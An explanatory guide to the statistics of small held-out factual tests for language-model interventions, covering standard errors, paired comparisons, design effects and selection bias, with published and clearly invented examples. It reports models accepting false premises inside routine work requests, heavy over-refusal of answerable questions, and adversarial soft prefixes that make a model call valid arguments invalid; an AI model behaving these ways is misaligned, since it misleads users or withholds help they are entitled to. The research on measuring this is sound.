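# Judging an intervention on a small factual test set: spread between splits and paired Wilcoxon tests

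## What a small held-out factual test measures

A held-out factual test is a set of questions or false claims that researchers give a language model to see how it responds when it lacks an answer or when the user has a fact wrong. Researchers mostly use these tests to judge an intervention, meaning a change to the model or its instructions. The intervention might be a new prompt, a fine-tune (further training on chosen examples) or a steering vector (a list of numbers added to the model's internal state while it writes). The model answers every item with and without the intervention, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

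An item is a single question or claim, and a split is a group of items on one topic, such as ten items on medicine. "Held-out" means that nobody used the item to build or tune the intervention. For example, a researcher with 90 false claims might derive a steering vector from 30 of them and hold out the other 60. Researchers hold items out because an intervention can look good on the examples used to build or tune it and have no effect on others. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) fixed their settings and measures on development data before they ran anything on held-out data.

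Many of these tests are small because good items take time to write and check. In a split of ten items, each item is worth ten percentage points, so a change that looks large may come from three or four answers.

### Refused, corrected or accepted

A grader, often a second language model whose labels people spot-check, labels each answer as a refusal, a correction or an acceptance. For example, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, asked models to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car didn't reach customers until 2012. A model refuses if it declines or says it doesn't know, corrects if it points out that 2008 is wrong or gives the right year, and accepts if it describes the 2008 launch as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when given the question alone, but wrote about the car's 2008 debut when the question was part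 of a request for formal LaTeX prose for a literature review.

The refusal rate is the share of items on which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Whether a high rate is good or bad depends on the items. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4o refused 4% of them and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83%. Every question had an answer in Wikipedia, which the models had presumably seen in training, so each refusal counted against the model. Another part of the benchmark used questions about animals, medicines and shops that do not exist, which the model should refuse to answer.

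The correction rate is the share of false-premise items on which the model points out or repairs the false claim:

correction rate = false-premise items corrected ÷ all false-premise items

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 20 models that read images. Its questions misdescribed something in a picture, for example by calling a train a bus. An answer counted as a correction if it said the description was wrong or used the right one, but not if it accepted or ignored the error. Averaged over the models, the correction rate was about 56% when the question named the wrong kind of object and about 15% when it gave the wrong location. The paper also checked how often the models "corrected" true descriptions, which was about 1% of the time. Any test of correction needs a check like this, since a model that objected to everything would score 100%.

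Researchers distinguish refusing, correcting and accepting differently, so two studies could grade the same transcripts and publish quite different rates without either having made a mistake. Che and Li used six labels, then counted refusals, rejected premises and expressions of uncertainty together as abstention, which makes sense if the question is whether the model withheld an answer. For their Wikipedia questions, Bang and colleagues told the grader not to count an attempt to correct the question as a refusal. Arena, a site that compares language models, reports results on BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions in five domains. When a model voices a doubt and then does what the user asked, Arena gives the answer a separate grade between clear pushback and acceptance.

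### A real case with 134 test items

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 false premises in 21 topics, from politics and history to agriculture. A language model drafted the premises and people reviewed each one. The researchers gave the models every premise both alone and inside a routine work request with a task, a format and often an instruction to leave out extra commentary.

Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, corrected 291 of the 300 false premises when they stood alone. It went along with 134 of those 291 in at least one of up to ten work requests per premise. Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression and used the 134 premises to test interventions.

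Their most successful intervention on this model was a steering vector. They wrote 30 premises, separate from the 300, and recorded the model's internal state when each premise appeared alone (where the model corrected it) and inside a work request (where it complied). They averaged the difference between the two states and added the resulting vector at one layer while the model wrote its answer. Steering raised the correction rate on the 134 items from 0% to 58.2%, or 78 items, including answers the grader marked as only partly challenging the claim.

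The rate without steering was 0% because the researchers kept exactly those items that Qwen3.5-9B had failed to correct. It therefore does not measure how the model handles false claims in general. Steering could not lower this rate, whereas most small tests start from a baseline somewhere in the middle, where an intervention can fix some answers and break others.

### An invented example with 60 items

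The figures in this table are invented. They describe a test with six topic splits of ten false-premise items each. The grader marked each answer as "corrected" or "not corrected", and refusals counted as "not corrected".

| Split | Items | Corrected before | Corrected after | Gained | Lost | Paired difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
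| 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| All | 60 | 21 (35%) | 32 (53%) | 16 | 5 | +11 |

"Before" means without the intervention and "after" means with it. A gained item is one that the model corrected only with the intervention, and a lost item is one that it corrected only without it. In split 1, the model corrected two items before and six after, because it gained five and lost one. In split 4, the total stayed the same because the model gained one item and lost another. Over the whole test, 21 items changed and 39 did not.

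The correction rate rose by 18 percentage points, from 35% to 53%. It rose by 37 points on splits 1, 3 and 5 combined, but did not rise on splits 2, 4 and 6 combined.

### The statistical terms

The standard deviation measures how far values typically are from their mean. Before the intervention, the six splits had correction rates of 20%, 50%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 60%. Their mean is 35% and their standard deviation is about 19 percentage points.

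The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would have if the study were repeated many times on new items. People often confuse it with the standard deviation of the data, so *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains the difference for medical authors. In Habibzadeh's example, 36 people have a mean blood sugar of 106 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of that mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, 30/√36 = 5. When Habibzadeh simulated the study 10,000 times, the means had a standard deviation of 5.01. Measuring more people would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same, because people would still differ from one another.

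The same formula works for yes/no outcomes. If a share *p* of the items are "yes", the standard deviation of the individual outcomes is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For the 35% in the table this is √(0.35 × 0.65) = 0.48, and dividing by √60 gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The calculation assumes the 60 items are independent, which may well be wrong when they come in groups of ten on the same topic.

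A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of valid uses. It usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so for the 35% it runs from roughly 23% to 47%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is how often such intervals contain the true value over many uses, not the chance that any single interval does.

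A paired result compares the same item, or the same split, under both conditions. In split 1 the paired difference is +4 items, or 40 points. Pairing is useful because some items are easy with or without the intervention and others are hard either way, and comparing each item with itself removes that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison for language-model tests in general, on the ground that it adds precision for free. The reason is a standard identity for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

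Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

*A* is an item's score after the intervention, and *B* is its score before. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the model tends to get the same items right in both conditions. If the "before" and "after" conditions had each used a different set of 60 items, the standard error of the 18-point rise would be about 8.9 points. With pairing, each item scores +1 if gained, −1 if lost and 0 if unchanged. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.56, so the standard error falls to 0.56/√60, or 7.3 points. The model has to answer the same items twice anyway, so pairing requires no extra runs.

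The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that the effect is exactly zero. In the example, it would be that the intervention does not change the model's chance of correcting a false claim.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In split 5, four items changed, and all four were gains. Under the null hypothesis that the intervention made no difference, a changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The probability that all four go the same way, in either direction, is therefore 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, so the result for split 5 is not significant on its own.

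The calculation that produces the p-value of 0.125 assumes that the intervention is useless, so the result can't be read as a 12.5% chance that this assumption is true. This mistake is common even among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, from students to statisticians and teachers of research methods.

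Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including the assumption that nobody picked out the result because it looked good. A researcher who reported only split 5, which has the cleanest record in the table, would violate that assumption.

Converting standard errors to p-values usually relies on a normal approximation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reserves for tests with more than about 100 items. For a test with 60 items, or with six splits, it is better to use methods that count or rank the outcomes directly, such as McNemar's test for items and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for splits.

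### Two questions about the table

Did the intervention help on these six topics? And would it help on new ones?

The model corrected 21 of the 60 false claims before the intervention and 32 after, and no inference is needed to describe its results on those items. Researchers use such a test to estimate how the model handles other false claims they might have written, and a different ten on the same topic could have given a different count.

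In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

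The same difficulty applies to topics. All 60 items give some information about whether the intervention helps with other claims about the same six topics, and the 16 gains against 5 losses look fairly encouraging. For topics outside the test, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 60. The paired differences for the six topics range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 40, and the intervention brought no improvement on two of the topics.

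## Why measured rates differ so much between small splits

Before the intervention, the model in the invented example corrected one false claim in ten on split 3 and six in ten on split 6. Three things can produce a gap like that. The model may really handle topic 6 better than topic 3. The ten claims in split 3 may happen to be hard, so that the model would have corrected more of another ten on the same topic. The model or the grader may be inconsistent, so that a second run on the same items would give a different count.

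In the steering experiment by Chen and colleagues, the steered model answered the same 134 items under five random seeds, and its correction rate had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. When the researchers kept one set of answers and resampled the items, the 95% interval ran from 49.9% to 66.5%, which corresponds to a standard error of about 4.2 points. Switching to a second grader changed the rate of each method they tested by at most 2.3 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* warns against reporting only the variation between seeds, since repeated runs on the same questions can't show how much the rate would change with different questions.

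### The standard error of a rate

Give an item a score of 1 if the model corrects it and 0 if not, and let *p* be the chance of a 1. The score then lies 1 − *p* above its mean with probability *p*, and *p* below its mean with probability 1 − *p*. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of corrected items out of *n* has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The rate is that number divided by *n*, and this divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

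SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Items (*n*) | One item is worth | SE at a true rate of 10% | SE at 35% | SE at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 points | 13.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 10 points | 9.5 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 5 points | 6.7 | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 2 points | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1 point | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 0.3 points | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. With ten items and a true rate of 35%, the range within two standard errors of the true rate is about 5% to 65%.

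The formula already accounts for some items being harder than others, as long as researchers draw the items independently from one pool and *p* is the average over that pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. In one example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and it answers each question once. The choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12 and the answers contribute 1/6. These add up to 1/4, which is *p*(1 − *p*) at 50%, so the formula includes both parts.

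A model's measured accuracy has a standard error even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions right. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is within normal variation.

Published tables follow the formula closely. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measured how often the model Tülu-3-8B refused 100 safe prompts, and reports 16.0% ± 3.7 without steering and 50.0% ± 5.0 with a low dose of one steering vector, which match the standard errors the formula gives for 100 items. At a higher dose the model refused all 100 prompts, so the table reports 100% ± 0.0. The formula uses the observed rate in place of the true one, so it wrongly gives a perfect score no uncertainty. The problem is much worse with ten items, because a model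 with a true rate of 74% still has a 5% chance of a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

### How far apart six splits land by chance

If the model's true correction rate is 35% on every topic, the measured rate on each split of ten has a standard error of 15.1 points. The difference between the rates on any two splits has a standard error of √2 × 15.1, or about 21 points.

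The gap between the best and worst of six splits is larger still, since it compares the luckiest split with the unluckiest. For six independent values from a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations, which gives 2.53 × 15.1 ≈ 38 points. An exact binomial calculation gives 37.5. For the same model, the expected range grows with the number of splits and would be about 56 points with 20 splits of ten.

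The baseline rates in the example run from 10% to 60%, a range of 50 points. Six topics that all had a true rate of 35% would produce a range at least that wide about 26% of the time.

### Testing whether the topics differ

A range depends on only two of the six splits. The standard deviation uses all of them, and for the baseline rates it is 18.7 points, against 15.1 expected from chance. A homogeneity test turns this comparison into a p-value. Its null hypothesis is that all the splits share one true rate. For splits of equal size *m*, the test statistic is

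χ² = Σ (*x* − *mp*)² / (*mp*(1 − *p*))

where *x* is the number of corrected items in a split and *p* is the pooled rate. In the example each split should have 3.5 corrected items on average. The actual counts are 2, 5, 1, 4, 3 and 6, and their squared distances from 3.5 add up to 17.5. Dividing by 10 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 2.275 gives χ² = 7.7.

Six splits give five degrees of freedom, because the pooled rate is estimated from the same data. If the topics were identical, the statistic would average about 5 and exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time. A value of 7.7 has a p-value of about 0.17. The approximation is a little rough here, since a common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected items of each kind per split, and the example has 3.5.

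A p-value of 0.17 means that the baseline data do not show a difference between the topics, but the topics may still differ. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves 18.7² − 15.1² ≈ 11², so the best single guess is that the true topic rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If that guess were right, the test would reach significance only about one time in five with six splits of ten. Even with a true standard deviation of 20 points, which would put typical topics anywhere from 15% to 55%, the test would reach significance only about half the time.

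Noise could also explain the variation in the intervention's effect between splits. In the example, the paired differences run from −10 to +40 points, a range of 50. The paired difference on a single item has a standard deviation of 0.56, so the mean difference on a split of ten has a standard error of 0.56/√10, or about 18 points. If the intervention had the same true effect on every topic, the expected range over six splits would still be about 45 points, and the equivalent homogeneity test gives a p-value of about 0.2. The intervention's apparent failure on topic 6 is therefore probably noise.

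### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

If topics do differ, the 60 items contain less information about new topics than 60 independent items would. Survey statisticians have long had this problem when they sample several people from the same neighborhood. Their measure of it is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies to language models:

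ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

At ρ = 0, an item's topic is unrelated to whether the model corrects it, while at ρ = 1, all items on a topic have the same outcome, so ten of them provide no more information than one.

The design effect is the actual variance of the pooled rate divided by the variance it would have if every item were independent. For groups of equal size it has a short derivation. Let each item have variance σ². Two items from the same group then have covariance ρσ². A group of *m* items contains *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its total is

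*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent items. The bracket is the design effect, which multiplies that variance and therefore multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect.

The standard estimate of ρ from the baseline results in the example is 0.056. Even a value this small matters, because each item shares a split with nine others, making the design effect 1 + 9 × 0.056 = 1.5. The 60 items are then worth about 40 independent ones, and the standard error of the 35% baseline rises from 6.2 points to 7.5. Six splits are too few to estimate ρ precisely. Zero is plausible, as the homogeneity test showed, but so is 0.2, which would give a design effect of 2.8 and an effective sample of about 21.

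The larger standard error applies only to claims about new topics. For these six topics alone it stays at about 6 points.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* models the same situation with a beta-binomial distribution. Each topic has its own true rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and the number of successes on the topic is binomial given that rate. Topic rates cluster more tightly as the parameter *d* increases, with ρ = 1/(*d* + 1). The example's ρ of 0.056 corresponds to *d* = 17.

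In published tests, ρ varies widely depending on what the items share. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates an average of about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. Its thousands of questions are therefore equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, and the 95% interval for a model with 75% accuracy widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

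Miller computed standard errors on three tests, with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. On MGSM, which contains the same math problems in ten languages, it was 1.88, which implies a within-group correlation ρ of roughly 0.28.

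### One hundred problems from ten templates

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much the spread grows when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school math problems made from templates, each of which yields many variants. A small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered the problems repeatedly. Qiu then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems in each of four ways, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same.

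| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | How often the ordinary 95% interval held the true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The true score here is the model's score on the whole pool of problems. The spread more than tripled from the first row to the last, while the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide. The interval depends on the number of problems and how much their scores vary, and neither changes when the problems share templates. A researcher with 100 problems from ten templates would therefore report the same precision as one with 100 problems from 100 templates, but the interval would miss the true score about half the time.

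The design effect accounts for most of this. On a separate pilot set, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so with ten problems per template the standard error should grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. The ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points, and 3.4 × 2.77 = 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The measured ratio between the last row and the first is about 3.5, larger than 2.77, because the first row draws 100 of the pool's 250 templates without repeats, which makes it unusually stable.

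Templates are an extreme case, since two variants of one problem may differ only in their details. Ten claims about medicine have much less in common. SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, may be a closer parallel. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems on this test and found a median ρ between projects of only 0.034. Even so, the standard deviation for a 40-task test rose from 7.1 points with randomly chosen tasks to 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two projects.

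The formula can fit the data well even when shared sources did not cause the spread. Qiu demonstrated this with MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems that carry no source labels, by sorting the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and treating the cells as sources. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of the cells, the formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. The correction also raised the coverage of the intervals from 58% to 95%. But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. The extra spread had arisen because some draws contained more hard problems than others. Qiu calls the formula "an accounting identity" because it fits whenever any grouping explains some of the variance.

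A test with topic splits can be misread in the same way. If split 3 in the example really is harder, the reason may be its topic, or its writer may have made the false claims subtler than those in the other splits. On SWE-bench, the median ρ between projects fell from 0.034 to 0.012 when Qiu adjusted for task difficulty.

### Spread in published tests

Chen and colleagues report how often Qwen3.5-9B treated a false premise as fact, without hedging, in at least one work request. The rate was 46% overall, but ranged from 0% for archaeology to 75% for business. Each of those two topics had only eight premises in the benchmark, so at a true rate of 46% the standard error is about 18 percentage points.

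The 75% for business is unremarkable, since six or more out of eight would happen about 10% of the time. For a topic chosen in advance, the probability of zero out of eight is only 0.7%. But archaeology is the lowest of about 20 topics, and the chance that at least one of them would come out at zero is about 4%. Some larger topics also differ from 46%, such as technology, at 67% with about 30 premises. So there are probably some real differences between topics, though much smaller than 75 points. Any exact test would be awkward because premises can belong to more than one topic.

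The same study gives much firmer evidence that the rate depends on the type of error. The model accepted 26 of 38 premises about invented product versions (68%), but only 24 of 85 that credited an achievement to the wrong person (28%). This 40-point gap is more than four times its standard error. It may also explain part of the spread between topics, if invented versions are more common in technology than in other topics.

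Measured rates vary less between large splits. Bang and colleagues generated their set of 5,000 Wikipedia questions three times and tested every model on each version. The standard deviation between versions averaged 0.64 points for the refusal rate and 0.56 for the share of correct answers. For 5,000 items, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.71 points. The rate of wrong answers among attempted questions varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.01 points, as expected, because some models refused most questions and left far fewer answers to count.

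Their questions about nonexistent things include 2,000 in each of four domains, so each rate has a standard error of about one point. GPT-4o described invented medicines as real 22% of the time, invented animals 68%, invented plants 82% and invented bacteria 91%, and chance cannot explain gaps that large. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct stayed between 9% and 14% in all four domains. Estimates of ρ from only four domains are crude, but they come to nearly 0.4 for GPT-4o and less than 0.01 for the Llama model. An estimate from one model may therefore be badly wrong for another, and Qiu likewise treats ρ as specific to each combination of model and benchmark.

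Splits can also differ for a reason unrelated to the test items. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained soft prefixes, short sequences of vectors placed before the prompt, to make models call valid arguments invalid. The prefixes flipped 60.9% of Gemma 4 31B's previously correct answers on the original split and between 90.6% and 99.0% on four other splits. Each test set had only six logical forms, each in four wordings, so the obvious guess is that the original six were hard to flip.

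That guess is wrong, because the new splits also changed which forms were used for training the prefixes and which for development. When Chen tested prefixes from the new splits on the original six forms, they flipped 100%. The low figure reflected the whole division of the data, including the training forms. A 95% interval that allowed for the choice of both test forms and trained prefixes ran from 43% to 78%. It still excluded all four other results, because every prefix used to compute it was trained on the same forms.

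The same could happen with any intervention built from examples. A steering vector built from a different set of false claims might work noticeably better or worse, and researchers can't calculate the size of that difference from the test items.

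## Choosing the items and the splits

Before writing any items, researchers need to decide whether their claim will be about the topics in the test or about topics in general. A company whose chatbot only answers questions on medicine and tax can test just those two topics, and adding items on each will make the result more precise. But a researcher who wants to say that a steering vector makes a model correct false claims in general is using the topics as a sample, and two topics are a tiny sample however many items each contains.

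### Many small splits or a few large ones

With a fixed number of items, more topics mean fewer items on each. The table below gives the standard error of the overall paired difference for a claim about new topics. It assumes 60 items that vary as much as those in the invented example, and adjusts the standard error for independent items, 7.3 points, by the design effect. In the example, the estimated intraclass correlation ρ of the paired differences is about 0.05, but with only six splits the true value could easily be 0.2.

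| Splits × items in each | SE at ρ = 0.05 | SE at ρ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 20 | 10.1 points | 15.9 points |
| 6 × 10 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| 12 × 5 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 30 × 2 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Writing more items on the same topics helps less and less. At ρ = 0.05, having 600 items on the same six topics would cut the standard error from 8.7 points to 5.6, while spreading 600 items over 60 topics would cut it to 2.8. Extra items help much less when they share a template. Qiu calculates that on GSM-Symbolic, going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

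In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) built an agent that answers business questions from a database and tested it on 80 tasks from ten template families. The agent beat a larger model by 23.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 38 points when Lee resampled the tasks. When Lee resampled the families instead, the interval widened to between −13 and 56 points, which includes zero. Ten families are too few for the second interval to be reliable either, and Lee concludes that the direction of the effect has better support than its size.

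Splits can also be too small, since researchers can learn almost nothing about a single topic from five items. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, handles this by testing hypotheses only on results pooled across domains. For each domain, which has 30 to 40 pairs of prompts, it reports an interval without a test, and it labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample". A researcher who plans to run a Wilcoxon test on the split results also needs at least six splits, because five cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

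Researchers can often estimate ρ from earlier results on similar items before they write any of their own. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the published results of three earlier systems to predict how much the spread would grow if a 40-task test came from two projects, with a median error of 1%. If there are no earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

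Giving every topic the same number of items also changes what the average means. When Qiu drew SWE-bench projects with equal probability, the average score was three to four points lower than on the full test, because small projects then counted as much as large ones.

### Keeping variants of one fact together

The false claim that the Tesla Model S launched in 2008 could produce several items, such as a paraphrase, a version with another wrong year and a version inside a work request. If one of these is used to build the intervention and another is in the test, the second is not really held out. All variants of a source fact should therefore stay together, either in the development data or in a single split of the test.

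This kind of leak is easy to miss. GSM-Symbolic has an ordinary version and two harder versions, all with templates made from the same 100 grade-school questions. Qiu first split the templates at each difficulty level separately into pilot and held-out sets, so no template was in both. But the pilot templates came from 32 to 37 original questions, and 28 to 37 of those questions also had a template from another level in the held-out set.

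Qiu then divided the data again by original question. The estimate of ρ for single attempts barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.74. For a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, the estimate fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and the corrected intervals covered the true score slightly less often. The new pilot had only 15 distinct questions, which may explain some of that change, so the leak had a modest effect at most. An intervention that learns from its development items could benefit much more from such a leak.

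Lee kept template families and paraphrases from crossing between splits, but still found a leak in a hand-written list of synonyms that the agent used to spot ambiguous questions. Five phrases in the list matched no development or validation question but matched all 16 ambiguous test questions, so they must have come from the test set. Lee deleted them before running the test, but acknowledges that this does not make the test clean, because other design decisions may also have drawn on knowledge of the test questions.

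### Tuning on separate items

Researchers usually try several layers and strengths for a steering vector, or several wordings for a prompt, and keep the best. This favors settings that happened to do well on the items used for the comparison. Suppose eight layers all have a true correction rate of 35%, and a researcher tries each on 20 items. If the layers' errors are independent, the best layer will score about 50% on average. Trying every layer on the same 20 items makes the errors correlated, which shrinks this bias but doesn't remove it. A fair estimate therefore requires testing the chosen setting on new items.

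Chen and colleagues tried eight layers and seven strengths on 20 items. The correction rate ranged from 5% at the last layer to 50% at layer 11, which they chose. Layer 15 corrected one item fewer. They describe the 20 items as a subset, apparently of the 134 test items, which would mean that the test included the tuning data. This probably had little effect on the result. The chosen setting corrected 10 of the 20, so if they were part of the 134, it corrected 68 of the other 114, or 60%, slightly more than the published 58.2%.

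Lee used 80 validation tasks to set a confidence threshold below which the agent would decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. Compared with having no threshold, the agent got one more validation task right but two fewer test tasks, mostly because it declined questions it could have answered. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, and there was little reason to expect a threshold chosen for a one-task advantage to help on the test.

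The agent's score also fell by 20 points between validation and test. Lee had used the validation set repeatedly during development, which may explain part of the fall. But the score of Lee's baseline, a larger model, fell by 17.5 points, so the test tasks were probably harder.

### Selecting items that the model got wrong

Testing an intervention only on items that the model failed without it can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the researcher in the invented example had first run the model without the intervention and kept only the 39 items that it failed to correct. The baseline on those items would be 0% by construction. The intervention corrected 16 of them, so the researcher would report a rise from 0% to 41%, instead of the 18-point rise in the full test. All five items that the model lost with the intervention would be among the 21 excluded.

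*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of commonsense errors in language models, states that the net gain equals the share of items rescued minus the share that regress. In the example, this is 27% − 8% = 18%, with each figure rounded separately. A test on the failures alone measures only the share rescued, and divides by the 39 failures instead of all 60 items.

A useless intervention can also look good on such a test. Suppose the model has a 35% chance of correcting each of 60 false claims on any run.

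1. On the first run, it corrects 21 claims and fails on 39. The 39 are no harder than the others and simply had bad luck.
2. The researcher keeps the 39 and records a baseline of 0%.
3. On a second run with no real change, the model corrects about 35% of them, or 14. The rate appears to rise from 0% to 35%.
4. The model also fails on about 14 of the 21 claims that it corrected the first time, but these are no longer in the test.

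This is regression to the mean. Its size depends on how consistent the model is. A re-run corrects a third of the earlier failures if the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and none if the model always fails on the same items.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each answered ten times. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Of the 454 questions that the older model got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. The asymmetry is partly built in, because scores near zero have little room to fall and Cacioli had excluded questions that both models always got wrong or always got right. Even so, a researcher who had tested the new version only on questions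 the old one failed would have seen a large improvement.

#### The 134 items and their controls

Chen and colleagues, for example, selected their 134 items for baseline failure. A premise qualified if the model failed on it at least once in up to ten work requests, so the set probably includes many borderline cases. A premise that the model accepts in only 10% of requests would have a 65% chance of qualifying after ten independent tries.

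Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main test, so the model always picks its most likely next word. Running it again without the intervention would produce the same answers and again correct 0% of the 134. This would rule out random sampling as the source of the gain, but not near-ties, where the model was close to correcting the claim and almost any disturbance might have made it do so. They also ran every method at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary. An untreated model would have been informative in that run, but they don't report one.

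A random-direction control deals with near-ties by adding a random vector of the same size at the same layer, which disturbs the model without pointing it toward correction. Chen and colleagues report a 10% correction rate with a random vector, against 50% with the learned one. The 50% matches their 20-item tuning runs rather than the 58.2% on the full set, so the control probably used those 20 items. If so, the random vector corrected two of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%.

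The control therefore makes it very unlikely that disturbance alone explains a rate of 58.2%, but it does not show how much disturbance contributes. It also used only one random vector, and another might have done better or worse. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used four random vectors per intervention. Chen and colleagues also ran an older steering method, aimed at truthfulness in general, on all 134 items. It corrected only 12.7%, which suggests that disturbing the model does not correct very many of them.

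LLaMA3.1-8B was not used to select the items, and its baseline on the same 134 was 39.6%. Steering raised this to 53.7%, a gain of 14 points, while the older method lowered it to 20.1%. Qwen3.5-9B could not show such a loss because its baseline was 0%. Its gain was 58 points, but the difference between the two gains does not isolate the effect of selection, because the models differ and Chen and colleagues counted partial corrections for Qwen3.5-9B but not for LLaMA3.1-8B.

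Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing items without looking at the tested model's answers, or by selecting on one run and measuring the baseline on another. With greedy decoding, the second run needs new wording. Either approach leaves fewer failures to work with. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* fixed its intervention in advance and tested it on reading-comprehension questions that it had not selected for failure. The model failed on only 27 of 621 rewritten questions, and each type of rewrite had between six and eleven failures, below the study's minimum of 20. The intervention helped on failures, but the study doesn't conclude that it helps in general.

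### True claims as controls

Each false claim should have a true counterpart that differs only in the false detail, so that the test can detect an intervention that merely makes the model object to everything. The counterpart of the Tesla item would be a question about the Model S at its launch in 2012.

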